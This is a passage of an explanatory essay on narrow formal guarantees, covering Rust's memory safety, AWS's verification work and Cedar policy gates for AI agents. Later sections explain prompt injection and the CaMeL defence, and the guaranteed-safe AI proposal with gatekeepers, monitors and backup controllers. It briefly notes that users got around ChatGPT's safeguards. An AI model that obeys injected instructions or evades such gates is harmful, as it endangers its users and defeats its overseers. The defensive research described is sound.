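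Cloudflare's new proxy, the program that handles incoming traffic, checked this limit in Rust code, and the check correctly returned an error. A Rust function that can fail returns a `Result`, which contains either a value or an error, and the caller decides how to handle each. Here the caller used `unwrap()`, which extracts a value but panics on an error, so the code panicked. Visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours, and Cloudflare did not fully restore service until 17:06 UTC. It called the outage its worst since 2019.

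No memory error occurred. A C program without the check might have written the extra entries over other data, with unpredictable results. Cloudflare's older proxy received the same list and did not crash, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked many people. Rust does not promise to prevent either failure. Cloudflare's planned remedies, also unrelated to memory, were to check its own configuration files as strictly as user input, add more ways to switch off features quickly and review how its proxy handles errors.

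### Android's figures and the CrabbyAVIF near-miss

Google has published the most detailed figures on Rust in a large product. It began writing much of Android's new code in Rust instead of C and C++, without rewriting the existing code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that this reduces risk quickly because people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. It estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024.

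In 2025, memory-safety errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Android by then contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

The one vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, a library for the image format AVIF. A mistake in `unsafe` code allowed the library to write past the end of a buffer. Google found the vulnerability before any public release but gave it a public identifier, CVE-2025-48530, so that the fix would get priority.

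Attackers could not have exploited the mistake on devices that use Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may access, so a program that runs past the end of such a block crashes before it can damage other data. The crash also helped reveal the bug, but Google's crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Some manufacturers use a different allocator, and Google is trying to make Scudo mandatory.

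The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on one vulnerability. But even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines, is some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

The age of the code is a bigger problem for the comparison, because most of Android's Rust is only a few years old and people have had less time to find its flaws. Google's estimate for five-year-old code implies that half of the flaws are found within about 1.7 to 2.8 years. If the average line of Rust was 18 months old, roughly 30% to 45% of its flaws would have been found, and the real gap would be two or three times smaller than it looks.

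Vander Stoep also doesn't say which years or which code the C and C++ figure covers. It may include code written before modern testing tools existed, or parts of Android that are unusually exposed to attack. New C++ code by the same teams would be a fairer comparison, but the post gives no vulnerability figures for it. The numbers also come from a company that has invested heavily in Rust. But even together, these biases seem very unlikely to explain a difference of several hundredfold.

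About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C and C++, we would expect about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is partly because Rust still applies some checks inside `unsafe` blocks, programmers hide `unsafe` code behind safe interfaces, and reviewers give it extra attention.

Google also found that it rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review. Many of the developers work in both languages, which makes this comparison fairer than the one for vulnerabilities. But Google didn't assign the tasks at random. Much of the Rust code is new, while a change to old C++ code can break something its author doesn't know about, so the language may explain only part of the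 difference. Still, developers who find that a safer language saves them time have a reason besides security to use it.

Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes a Rust component that Google added to the Pixel 10's modem software in 2026 to read replies from the domain name system (DNS). Android as a whole still has serious flaws. The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports 85 fixes in December 2026, two of them for flaws that could let attackers run their own code on a phone without any action by its user.

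### Errors in unsafe code across public packages

Google's developers have unusually good reviewers and tools. *RUDRA* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides an independent measurement for Rust code in general. It describes an analyzer that looks for three kinds of mistake in `unsafe` code. The analyzer could process about 33,000 of the 43,000 packages in Rust's public registry, and it found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs in 145 of them. These made up about half of all the memory-safety bugs in Rust's official security database since 2016.

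Two of the bugs were in the standard library and one was in the compiler's own code. On average, the bugs had gone unnoticed for more than three years. One mistake the analyzer detected, which the Rust developers had already fixed independently, shows how subtle they can be. The method `retain` goes through a string and uses a function supplied by the caller to decide which characters to keep. Suppose the string is `0è0`, in which `è` occupies two bytes. If the caller's function removes the first `0` and keeps the `è`, `retain` moves the `è` one byte to the left, leaving a copy of its second byte behind. Normally `retain` corrects this at the end, but if the caller's function panics at the last character, the string keeps the stray byte and is no longer valid text. Other code in the standard library relies on every string being valid, so it may then access memory incorrectly. The repaired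 version sets the string's length to zero first, so a panic leaves an empty string.

Bae and colleagues took six packages that already had automatic tests with random inputs and ran the tests for 24 hours each, but found none of the bugs that the analyzer had found. Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs while watching for forbidden memory accesses, also missed all nine bugs it was tried on. A test passes one particular function to `retain`, usually a well-behaved one, but the interface has to be safe for every function a caller could write. The analyzer raised many false alarms, with about half of its reports being real bugs at the strictest setting and a fifth at the loosest.

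The bugs affected about 0.4% of the analyzed packages, but this is a minimum because the analyzer looked for only three patterns. Rust programmers also count more things as bugs than C programmers do. In C, if a program passes an invalid address to the printing function `printf` and crashes, the bug is in the program, not in `printf`. In Rust, a safe function has a memory-safety bug if any permitted input could cause a memory error, even if no existing program uses that input. Bug counts for Rust and C libraries are therefore not directly comparable.

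Calls to other languages are another weak point. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2025) points out that Miri cannot find bugs in foreign functions. For `unsafe` code itself, *CULPA* (2026), by Chen, Lu and colleagues, presents an analyzer that starts from the safety requirements of unsafe operations instead of a few known error patterns.

### Rust in the Linux kernel

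Linux developers first accepted Rust into the kernel in 2022, as a reversible experiment. At a meeting in December 2025 they declared it a success. *Leading items* (2025), from the Linux news site LWN.net, reports that Rust code in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year and that millions of Android devices were already running some of it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, said that drivers written in Rust were proving far safer than those in C. The maintainer of the graphics code expected to require Rust for new drivers in about a year.

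Kroah-Hartman also said at the meeting that no Rust code in the kernel had yet received a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. The first CVE for such code followed within days. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes a bug in Binder, the part of the kernel through which Android programs communicate, which Google's developers had rewritten in Rust. An `unsafe` operation removed an item from a doubly linked list. According to the comment above it, this was safe because the item was always in that list or in none. But another function moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock and worked through them. If a second thread removed an item during that work, both threads could change the same pointers at once and corrupt memory.

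The comment was a small informal proof, and one of its assumptions was false. The compiler could not check the proof, but the `unsafe` marking helped locate the error, since the memory corruption had to involve an `unsafe` operation. The developers fixed the error by removing items directly from the original list, which made the comment true.

It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* emphasises that the bug does not let attackers take over a system, and that Kroah-Hartman announced it alongside more than 150 vulnerabilities in C code. Both points need some caution. The public record describes only a crash, but it rates the bug's severity at 7.8 out of 10, a score that assumes an attacker with local access could also read and change data. The comparison with C does not account for how little Rust the kernel contained, which in April 2025 was about 25,000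 lines, against 34 million lines of C, according to Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'*. Even after growing fivefold, Rust would have made up less than 0.4% of the code, so one vulnerability in 150 is more than its share. However, this announcement is not a fair sample, because it is singled out for containing the first Rust vulnerability after years without one.

Work on Rust for Linux has continued to grow. The Rust Foundation's *Rust Program Manager Updates* (2026) reports that the kernel developers' list of needed language features grew from one goal to thirteen in two years.

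### A strong guarantee for a narrow property

Rust guarantees memory safety and freedom from data races, which is much less than a full proof of correctness, and leaves everything else to the programmer. It also lets programmers bypass some checks in code marked `unsafe`, and it checks array accesses at run time, as Java does. Limiting which properties are guaranteed, allowing exceptions, and checking at run time are three of the five ways to weaken a guarantee that Jackson and Wing's argument for partial methods suggests.

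But Rust's designers kept soundness and gave up completeness, whereas Coverity and RacerD deliberately miss some errors. Rust's compiler rejects some correct programs, so programmers have to restructure them or write an `unsafe` block. Apart from compiler bugs, any memory error comes from a mistake in code marked `unsafe` or in code that the marked code depends on, even if the crash happens somewhere else. TypeScript can miss type errors even in code that never uses its escape hatch, `any`.

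A single error in an `unsafe` block can corrupt any part of a program, so Rust's guarantee is only as strong as the least careful library the program uses. But a language without exceptions was hardly a realistic alternative. Jung and colleagues explain that a type system able to verify libraries such as `Arc` would have to be a general theorem prover, with an expert to operate it. Java and Python avoid `unsafe` blocks in ordinary programs by building such features into the language, but their standard implementations are largely written in C or C++, so they also rely on code that no type checker has shown to be memory safe.

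Memory safety was also a good choice of narrow property. It means the same thing for every program, so nobody has to write a specification for it, whereas seL4's developers had to write one for their kernel. Because so many serious vulnerabilities are memory errors, preventing only these removes much of the danger.

### Government pressure and AI translation

Governments have encouraged the change without requiring it. The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in 2022. In 2024 the White House urged software companies to adopt them, in a report that described formal methods as a complementary approach. Later that year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI asked companies with products in unsafe languages to publish a plan for memory safety by the start of 2026, with no penalty for ignoring the request. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which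 applies from December 2027, legally requires manufacturers to make products secure and fix vulnerabilities, but it doesn't prescribe a language.

Advice about new code does not address the billions of lines of C and C++ already in use. Programs that translate C into Rust by fixed rules have existed for years, but they reproduce C's pointers as raw pointers, so most of the result is `unsafe` and no safer than the original. To produce safe Rust, a translator has to work out which part of the program owns each piece of memory, which the C code often doesn't state. In 2024 DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR to automate this translation, and it expected researchers to use language models among other techniques. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, announced a goal of eliminating all of the company's C and C++ by 2030 with the help of AI. He later clarified that this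 was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows this way.

Rust suits this use because its compiler applies the same checks to code from a model as to code from a person. If a translation contains no `unsafe` blocks, and the compiler and libraries are sound, the new code is memory safe whether or not the model is trustworthy. The compiler cannot check whether the translation still does what the C program did. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, a method also used with Csmith to test compilers, but this tests only some of the possible behaviour. Sometimes the two versions should differ. If the C program contains a use-after-free, a faithful translation into safe Rust is impossible, and someone has to decide what the original programmer meant.

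## Exact checks of narrow rules, from Amazon's cloud to AI agents (2011–2026)

Rust's compiler guarantees memory safety, but no compiler checks that a storage service returns the data its customers stored. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has used formal methods on such problems since 2011, and it has weakened them in two ways. Its engineers check demanding properties of complicated software on a limited number of cases, and they keep access rules simple so that they can get exact answers covering every case. AWS now also sells exact checks of simple rules for AI agents, in which a language model acts through tools such as email or a payment system.

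### Exploring every state of a small model

TLA+, created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, is a language for describing a design before anyone writes the program. A description gives the possible starting states and the steps that lead from one state to the next. A model checker examines the states.

Suppose two servers each add 1 to a shared counter by reading it and writing back a number one higher. A state consists of the counter's value and how far each server has got. The counter starts at 0 and either server may read it first, so the starting state has two successors. The checker lists the successors of each of those and continues until it finds no new states. This design has 12 states. In one of them, both servers have finished but the counter is 1. The checker reports a shortest path to that state. On this path, both servers read 0 before either writes, so both write 1.

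The search covers every order of events, including orders that no tester would think of, but only for two servers that each make one addition. Finding no errors would not establish that the design works with three servers. Each extra server or step multiplies the number of states, so engineers have to limit the search, which makes it bounded in Jackson and Wing's sense.

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes a bug that this method found in the design of the database DynamoDB. The bug could cause data loss, and triggering it took at least 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. But the engineers had no way to know whether the finished code matched the design they had checked. They also could not use TLA+ to predict slowdowns that arise when many machines react to each other.

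### ShardStore and its 450-line specification

AWS later applied formal methods to the code itself in ShardStore, a storage program for its file-storage service S3. ShardStore has about 44,000 lines of Rust, and its engineers change the code all the time. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) considered full proof impractical for a program of this size and complexity.

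They wrote reference models instead. A reference model is a simple program that offers the same operations as a part of ShardStore and should give the same answers. For example, ShardStore keeps its index partly in memory and partly on disk and reorganises it in the background, while the reference model of the index is an ordinary lookup table. The reference models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the implementation.

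A test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, cleaning up the disk, restarting and reading the value back. It runs the sequence on both ShardStore and the model and compares the results after each step. Programmers call this property-based testing. The team runs tens of millions of sequences before each release. To test crashes, the team added them to the sequences and extended the models to specify which recent changes a crash may lose.

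These tests found one bug that depended on an unlikely coincidence. ShardStore puts a two-byte marker and a random identifier in front of each piece of data on disk, and repeats the identifier at the end. In the failure, the end of one piece spilled onto a second disk page, and a crash lost that page. After restarting, ShardStore wrote a new piece there, starting with the marker. If the lost bytes of the old identifier happened to equal the marker, the old piece looked intact again. The clean-up routine then skipped the new piece, which overlapped the old one, and lost it. With two spilled bytes, the chance of a match is 1 in 65,536. The developer found the problem before submitting the change for review.

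Errors like the one in the counter example depend on the order in which threads run, so they need a different tool. The team checked small pieces of code with Loom, a model checker that tries every order. Larger tests have tens of thousands of steps, and some have over a million, which is far too many for Loom. The team built Shuttle for these tests, and it tries random orders.

The checks stopped 16 issues from reaching production: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving the order in which threads ran. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models, so even a specification this small contained errors.

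Two experts worked on the checks for nine months and a third for three, a total of 21 person-months. The seL4 team spent eleven person-years on its kernel's proof, about 30 times as much work per line of code. ShardStore's own engineers, who had no experience with formal methods, then took over most of the work on the checks. By 2021 they had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the models and checks.

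In exchange, AWS accepted that the checks can miss bugs. They don't cover crashes while several threads are running, or what happens when a disk is full. In one case, a human reviewer found a bug that the tests had missed because they all used a very large cache (a store of recently used data) and so rarely ran the code for data missing from it. Bornholt and colleagues knew of no missed bug that had reached production, but they could not rule one out. S3 also keeps copies of data on several machines, so a crash bug on one machine does not lose a customer's files.

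The team proved that one part of ShardStore, the code that reads data back from disk, never panics, whatever bytes it finds there, up to a size limit. A panic on unexpected input brought down Cloudflare's proxy. Above the size limit, the team again relied on random tests.

### How Zelkova answers a question about every request

AWS customers write access policies that specify who may do what with their data. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) presented Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into logical formulas. It passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

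Their example concerns the files of a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. If `p` is the person making a request and `r` is the file, the policies become:

```
X:  (p = students and r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
    or (p = tas and (r = cs240/Exam.pdf or r = cs240/Answer.pdf))

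Y:  r starts with "cs240/"
    and not (p = students and r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
```

To check whether Y allows everything that X allows, Zelkova has the solver look for a request that makes X true and Y false. If `p` is `students`, X is true only for the exam, which is in the folder and is not the answer file, so Y is also true. If `p` is `tas`, both files are in the folder and Y's exception does not apply, so Y is again true. No request makes X true and Y false, so Y allows everything that X allows. This proof covers every possible person and file name.

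In the other direction, the solver looks for a request that makes Y true and X false, and can easily find one. If a stranger asks for `cs240/Answer.pdf`, Y allows it, because Y's exception covers only students. Whoever wrote Y wanted to keep the answers from students but published them to everyone else.

AWS policies can contain wildcards, such as `cs240/*` for every file in the folder. Wildcards put Zelkova's questions in a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. Zelkova still answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. If the solvers take too long, it returns "unknown", so it doesn't always give an answer, but it remains sound.

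By 2018, AWS services ran Zelkova millions of times a day, mostly without their users knowing. S3's website, for instance, uses Zelkova's result to label each storage folder "Public" or "Not public". Customers don't have to write a specification, because AWS has supplied one that, like memory safety, makes sense for everybody. If Zelkova translates the policy correctly and the solver is right, no possible request gives the general public access to a folder labelled "Not public". The owner can't learn from the label whether the people who do have access should have it.

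### Cedar, a language designed for exact answers

Zelkova had to handle an existing policy language, but AWS designed its newer language, Cedar, together with the analysis for it. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* what they left out to make exact answers possible. A Cedar policy cannot contain general loops or change any data. It can multiply a number only by a constant, and its text matching is basic.

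Groups still caused a problem because, in Cedar, a team can belong to another team but two teams cannot belong to each other. A solver without this rule would treat "team A is in team B and team B is in team A" as possible and raise a false alarm. Applying the rule to all teams would prevent this, but the solver might then never finish. A policy refers to only a limited number of people and groups, so Cedar's compiler adds the rule only for those, in this case A and B.

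Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that this is enough. The analysis is sound, complete and always finishes. Rice's theorem rules out that combination for programs in general, but not for a language this limited. In their tests, encoding and solving a question took about 75 milliseconds on average.

In one example, a developer rewrites the policies of a to-do list application where interns may not create lists. The analysis shows that the new policies allow less than the old ones, because they also stop interns from viewing lists they already own.

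The designers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and that a policy forbidding a request overrides any that permit it. These proofs concern a model of Cedar. Customers run a Rust program that nobody has proved correct, so Cedar's trusted base includes that code. Its developers test it heavily against the model with random inputs, much as with ShardStore, and have found nearly two dozen bugs this way.

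### Rules between an agent and its tools

AWS uses Cedar to limit what AI agents can do on its platform Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools, which checks each request against the customer's policies before allowing it. An example in Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* concerns a tool that pays refunds. In simplified form, the policy is:

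```
permit(principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { principal.role == "refund-agent" && context.amount < 200 };
```

`principal` is the user on whose behalf the agent acts. If no other policy permits refunds, the gateway blocks every refund of 200 or more, and every refund for a user without the right role, whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. The gateway does not rely on the model's judgement, which is an advantage over instructing the model not to pay large refunds, because the model might misunderstand or ignore the instruction.

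The guarantee assumes that the agent can reach the payment system only through the gateway, that the user's role is recorded correctly, and that the tool pays the amount stated in the request. The policy also has to express what the company wants. Customers can write rules in English and have AWS convert them to Cedar. Cedar's analysis can compare two versions of a policy exactly, but it cannot check whether either matches the English rule.

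An agent that obeys this policy can still refund the wrong customer, the same order twice or somebody who never bought anything. The policy covers the user's role and the amount, not whether the customer is owed money. To judge the consequences of a payment, the gateway would need a model of the world, as the gatekeepers have in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI.

In June 2026, AWS added content filters to the gateway to supplement its exact rules, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The filters try to detect attacks and leaks of sensitive data. Such filters can cover harms that are hard to describe in a Cedar policy, but there is no proof that they catch every case.

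### Logic checks on a model's answers

AWS also sells automated reasoning checks for chatbots that answer questions about a company's rules. A language model first translates the company's document into logic. *VERAFI* (2025), which uses this method for financial rules, explains that each rule has a formal and a plain-language version, so people can compare them. When the chatbot answers a question, the system translates the answer too, and a solver checks it against the rules.

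Suppose employees qualify for parental leave after twelve months. The formal rule might be that `eligible` is true exactly when `months >= 12`. If the chatbot tells an employee with eight months of service that they qualify, the answer translates to `months = 8` and `eligible = true`. The solver proves that these values contradict the rule, and the system flags the answer.

The solver's verdict is reliable for the formulas it receives, but the whole system also depends on how well the document and the answer are translated into those formulas. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) points out that researchers rarely scrutinise this kind of translation, and that ordinary language is often ambiguous. "After twelve months", for instance, might or might not include a period of unpaid leave. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which concerns formal checks on agents' tool calls,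 likewise notes that the reliability of such methods depends on the formalization. AWS accepts this limit in an article listed under HKU SPACE, *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), which restricts the method to precise rules and excludes ambiguous situations and subjective decisions.

AWS's main performance figure is "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", from *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). AWS still advertised up to 99% in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A valid proof does not have an accuracy rate, so the figure presumably reflects errors in translation, and "up to" makes it a best case. Customers also need to know how many wrong answers get through. A rate for detecting correct answers doesn't measure that,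 because a checker that approved everything would score 100%.

An answer can also pass the check and still mislead the employee. The chatbot may have their start date wrong, or leave out an exception they needed to know about.

### CaMeL and instructions hidden in data

Agents that read email or web pages are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a document the agent reads. A language model cannot reliably tell these from its user's instructions. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a defence called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL restricts what text from outside can affect, rather than trying to make the model better at resisting attacks.

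Suppose a user wants to send some meeting notes to Bob, whose address is in the notes. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A "privileged" model, which sees the request but not the notes, writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts Bob's address and sends him the notes.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs to extract something from a text, it calls a "quarantined" model, which can read the text but has no tools.
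3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might forbid sending the notes to anyone who is not allowed to read them.

An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without access to the notes. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the policy.

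Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee precisely in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The agent can carry out only a plan that depends solely on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text may affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but it cannot create a new one. Every tool call must satisfy the security policy.

This assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the interpreter and its labels are correct, and that the policy forbids the right things. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises writing the plans in a restricted form of Python, because some of Python's features make it hard to guarantee where information flows. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately does not guarantee that a team of agents is secure.

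Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Agents completed 84% of the tasks without CaMeL and 77% with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents and found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection and 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent.

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 49. CaMeL and the team's own extension of it both blocked the same 17 tasks. A person who had to approve each blocked action might soon stop reading the requests carefully, much as Coverity's customers began to ignore its reports. On another 22 tasks, both systems allowed the agent's plan, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably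 make fewer such mistakes, but CaMeL would not detect those that remained.

CaMeL's policies also consider one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express rules about a whole task, such as requiring an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network or to close every incident report it opens. The extension, CaMeLoT, checks such rules before the agent uses any tools. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and explores them with a model checker, as with a TLA+ design. To keep the number of states finite, it assumes that a loop may stop after any number of rounds. This simplification may cause it to reject a safe plan, but does not cause it to miss violations.

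Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security team's agent and, for each rule, one unsafe plan that violated it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL cannot express them, so the result shows what CaMeLoT can check but doesn't measure how often agents make such plans.

They also tried to check whether a plan does what the user asked. A language model proposes requirements based on the user's request, such as that the agent must eventually send a certain message, and ordinary code translates them into logic. The code rejects requirements that refer to nonexistent tools, but it cannot check whether the model has understood the user, so the model's interpretation becomes part of the trusted base.

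## The guaranteed-safe AI proposal and its weaker versions (2023–2025)

Amazon's gateway checks an AI agent's requests, but it has no model of the world for judging their consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such models for powerful AI systems and proving that the systems' effects stay within agreed limits. It argues that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence, because users and attackers find failures that testers miss. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

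Jeannette Wing, one of the paper's 17 authors, co-wrote a 1996 article with Daniel Jackson arguing that most projects should not attempt full proof. The two positions are compatible because the 1996 article made an exception for safety-critical work, and the 2024 paper compares powerful AI to aircraft and nuclear power plants.

### A guarantee for a small power grid

Suppose an AI system decides every five minutes how two power stations should supply a town. Station A is far from the town and connected to it by a line that overheats above 80 megawatts (MW). Station B is in the town and can supply up to 40 MW. It automatically makes up the difference between the town's demand and A's output, so the AI only chooses A's output.

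The world model might be that the town will use between 90 and 110 MW over the next five minutes, and that B will supply whatever A does not. The safety specification is that the line never carries more than 80 MW and that B never has to supply less than 0 or more than 40 MW. The verifier checks each setting the AI proposes. If the AI proposes 75 MW, B will have to supply between 15 and 35 MW, so the setting is safe for every demand in the range. If it proposes 65 MW, B might have to supply as much as 45 MW, so the verifier rejects the setting. Any setting from 70 to 80 MW passes.

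Astrée applies the same reasoning with ranges to programs. The verifier's check doesn't depend on how the AI chose 75 MW, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. A verifier placed between an AI system and the world in this way is called a gatekeeper.

Real demand might leave the predicted range, so the guarantee has to be quantitative. If the probability of this in the model is at most one in 10,000 per period, the verifier can guarantee a failure rate no higher than that, relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide which rate is acceptable, ideally through public deliberation. Nobody can give a reliable probability for some things, such as what a particular person will do. The model can instead list the possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to check all of them.

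The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The toy model doesn't meet this requirement, since it leaves out storms, broken equipment and sabotage. The requirement is much harder to meet for some of the paper's eight examples than for others. A world model for stabilising the climate has to describe the climate, while one for translating C into Rust only has to describe the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do.

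### The scales, and where existing tools fall

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would bring if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
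| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised property-based tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for bad inputs |
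| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by humans | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
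| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a verifier at levels 8 to 10 for strong guarantees. Its formal definition is looser, since it also admits guarantees that hold only as computing power grows without limit, as at verifier levels 6 and 7. The methods it suggests for building world models would reach levels 2 to 5 on the world-model scale. Some of the near-term uses it recommends, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, need only a limited, hand-written specification, which is level 3 on the specification scale.

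A sound type checker is a level 9 verifier, because it proves that a type error has probability zero. Its specification is at level 3. Its world model is arguably at level 5, because the guarantee holds for any input from any world. But it would also accept a program that cuts off a town's power. The world-model scale fits type checkers poorly, because a specification that doesn't refer to the world can easily hold in every possible world.

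Amazon's policy check for agents also combines a level 9 verifier with a level 3 specification. The check needs no world model beyond the assumption that the gateway works if the aim is only to block large refunds. But if the aim is to pay only customers the company owes, the check has no model of which customers those are, so its world model is level 0.

Infer is harder to place on the verifier scale. Levels up to 8 describe various kinds of testing and higher levels describe sound bounds, whereas Infer reasons about code without running it and misses some errors by design. Nobody can say how much it leaves unchecked, so it falls short of level 8 and, strictly speaking, provides no quantitative guarantee. Infer helped Facebook's developers fix many bugs, but that doesn't raise its level because the scale measures confidence that a system is safe. AWS's random tests of ShardStore are easier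 to place, at level 3.

Several of the weakenings that helped formal methods spread are therefore part of the proposal. It allows narrow properties, proofs that cover a limited period and checks at run time. It rules out tools that miss errors by design, unless somebody can bound how often they miss them. That would exclude Coverity, Infer and TypeScript's type checker. The scales don't mention escape hatches, but letting a grid operator overrule the gatekeeper in an emergency would be one.

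### Model errors, short horizons and backup controllers

A proof about a world model is only as reliable as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues account for model error with a simple calculation. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI system is safe for *n* steps relative to the model. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

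With ε = 0.001, this bound is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps. At one step every five minutes, 1,000 steps take about three and a half days. To keep the bound at 99% for a year at that rate, ε would have to be about one in ten million.

Many errors in the model are harmless, so the grid's chance of failing within days may be lower than 63%. For example, if demand reaches 111 MW while A supplies 75 MW, B can easily supply the other 36 MW, although the proof does not cover that case. The formula also assumes that the chance of an error stays below ε at every step, given that the model has been right so far. Without this assumption, the bound is 1 − *n*ε, which reaches zero at 1,000 steps.

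One response is to let the AI run only for a short period and stop it unless the verifier approves the next period. Proofs about short periods are also easier to find. But dividing 1,000 steps into 100 periods of 10 does not improve the overall bound, because 100 periods with a bound of 99% each still give about 37%. Short periods make the system safer only if operators use the breaks to measure the world again and correct the model, which lowers ε.

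Another response is to detect the model's errors while the system runs. A monitor could compare the town's actual demand with the predicted range and switch to a simpler backup controller as soon as demand leaves that range. If the monitor and backup dealt with 99 out of 100 model errors in time, the effective ε would fall to 0.00001, and the bound for 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to 99%.

The backup is necessary because stopping can be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving self-driving car. Cloudflare's outage began when a run-time check stopped a program that had no backup. In the grid, the backup might disconnect factories that have agreed to be cut off in return for cheaper power.

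Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a design called black-box simplex that makes the proofs much shorter (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). Before each step, the verifier checks only that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards, so nobody has to prove that the AI's long-term plan is safe. If the AI is about to leave the region where this is possible, the backup takes over. The verifier may need to look only about two steps ahead.

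Somebody still has to prove that the backup works, and the system must always be able to reach a safe state. That is plausible for a grid or a vehicle. DARPA's researchers used a similar monitor to keep their aircraft within a permitted area. But no backup controller can recall a dangerous virus, or instructions for making one, after the AI has released them.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path"

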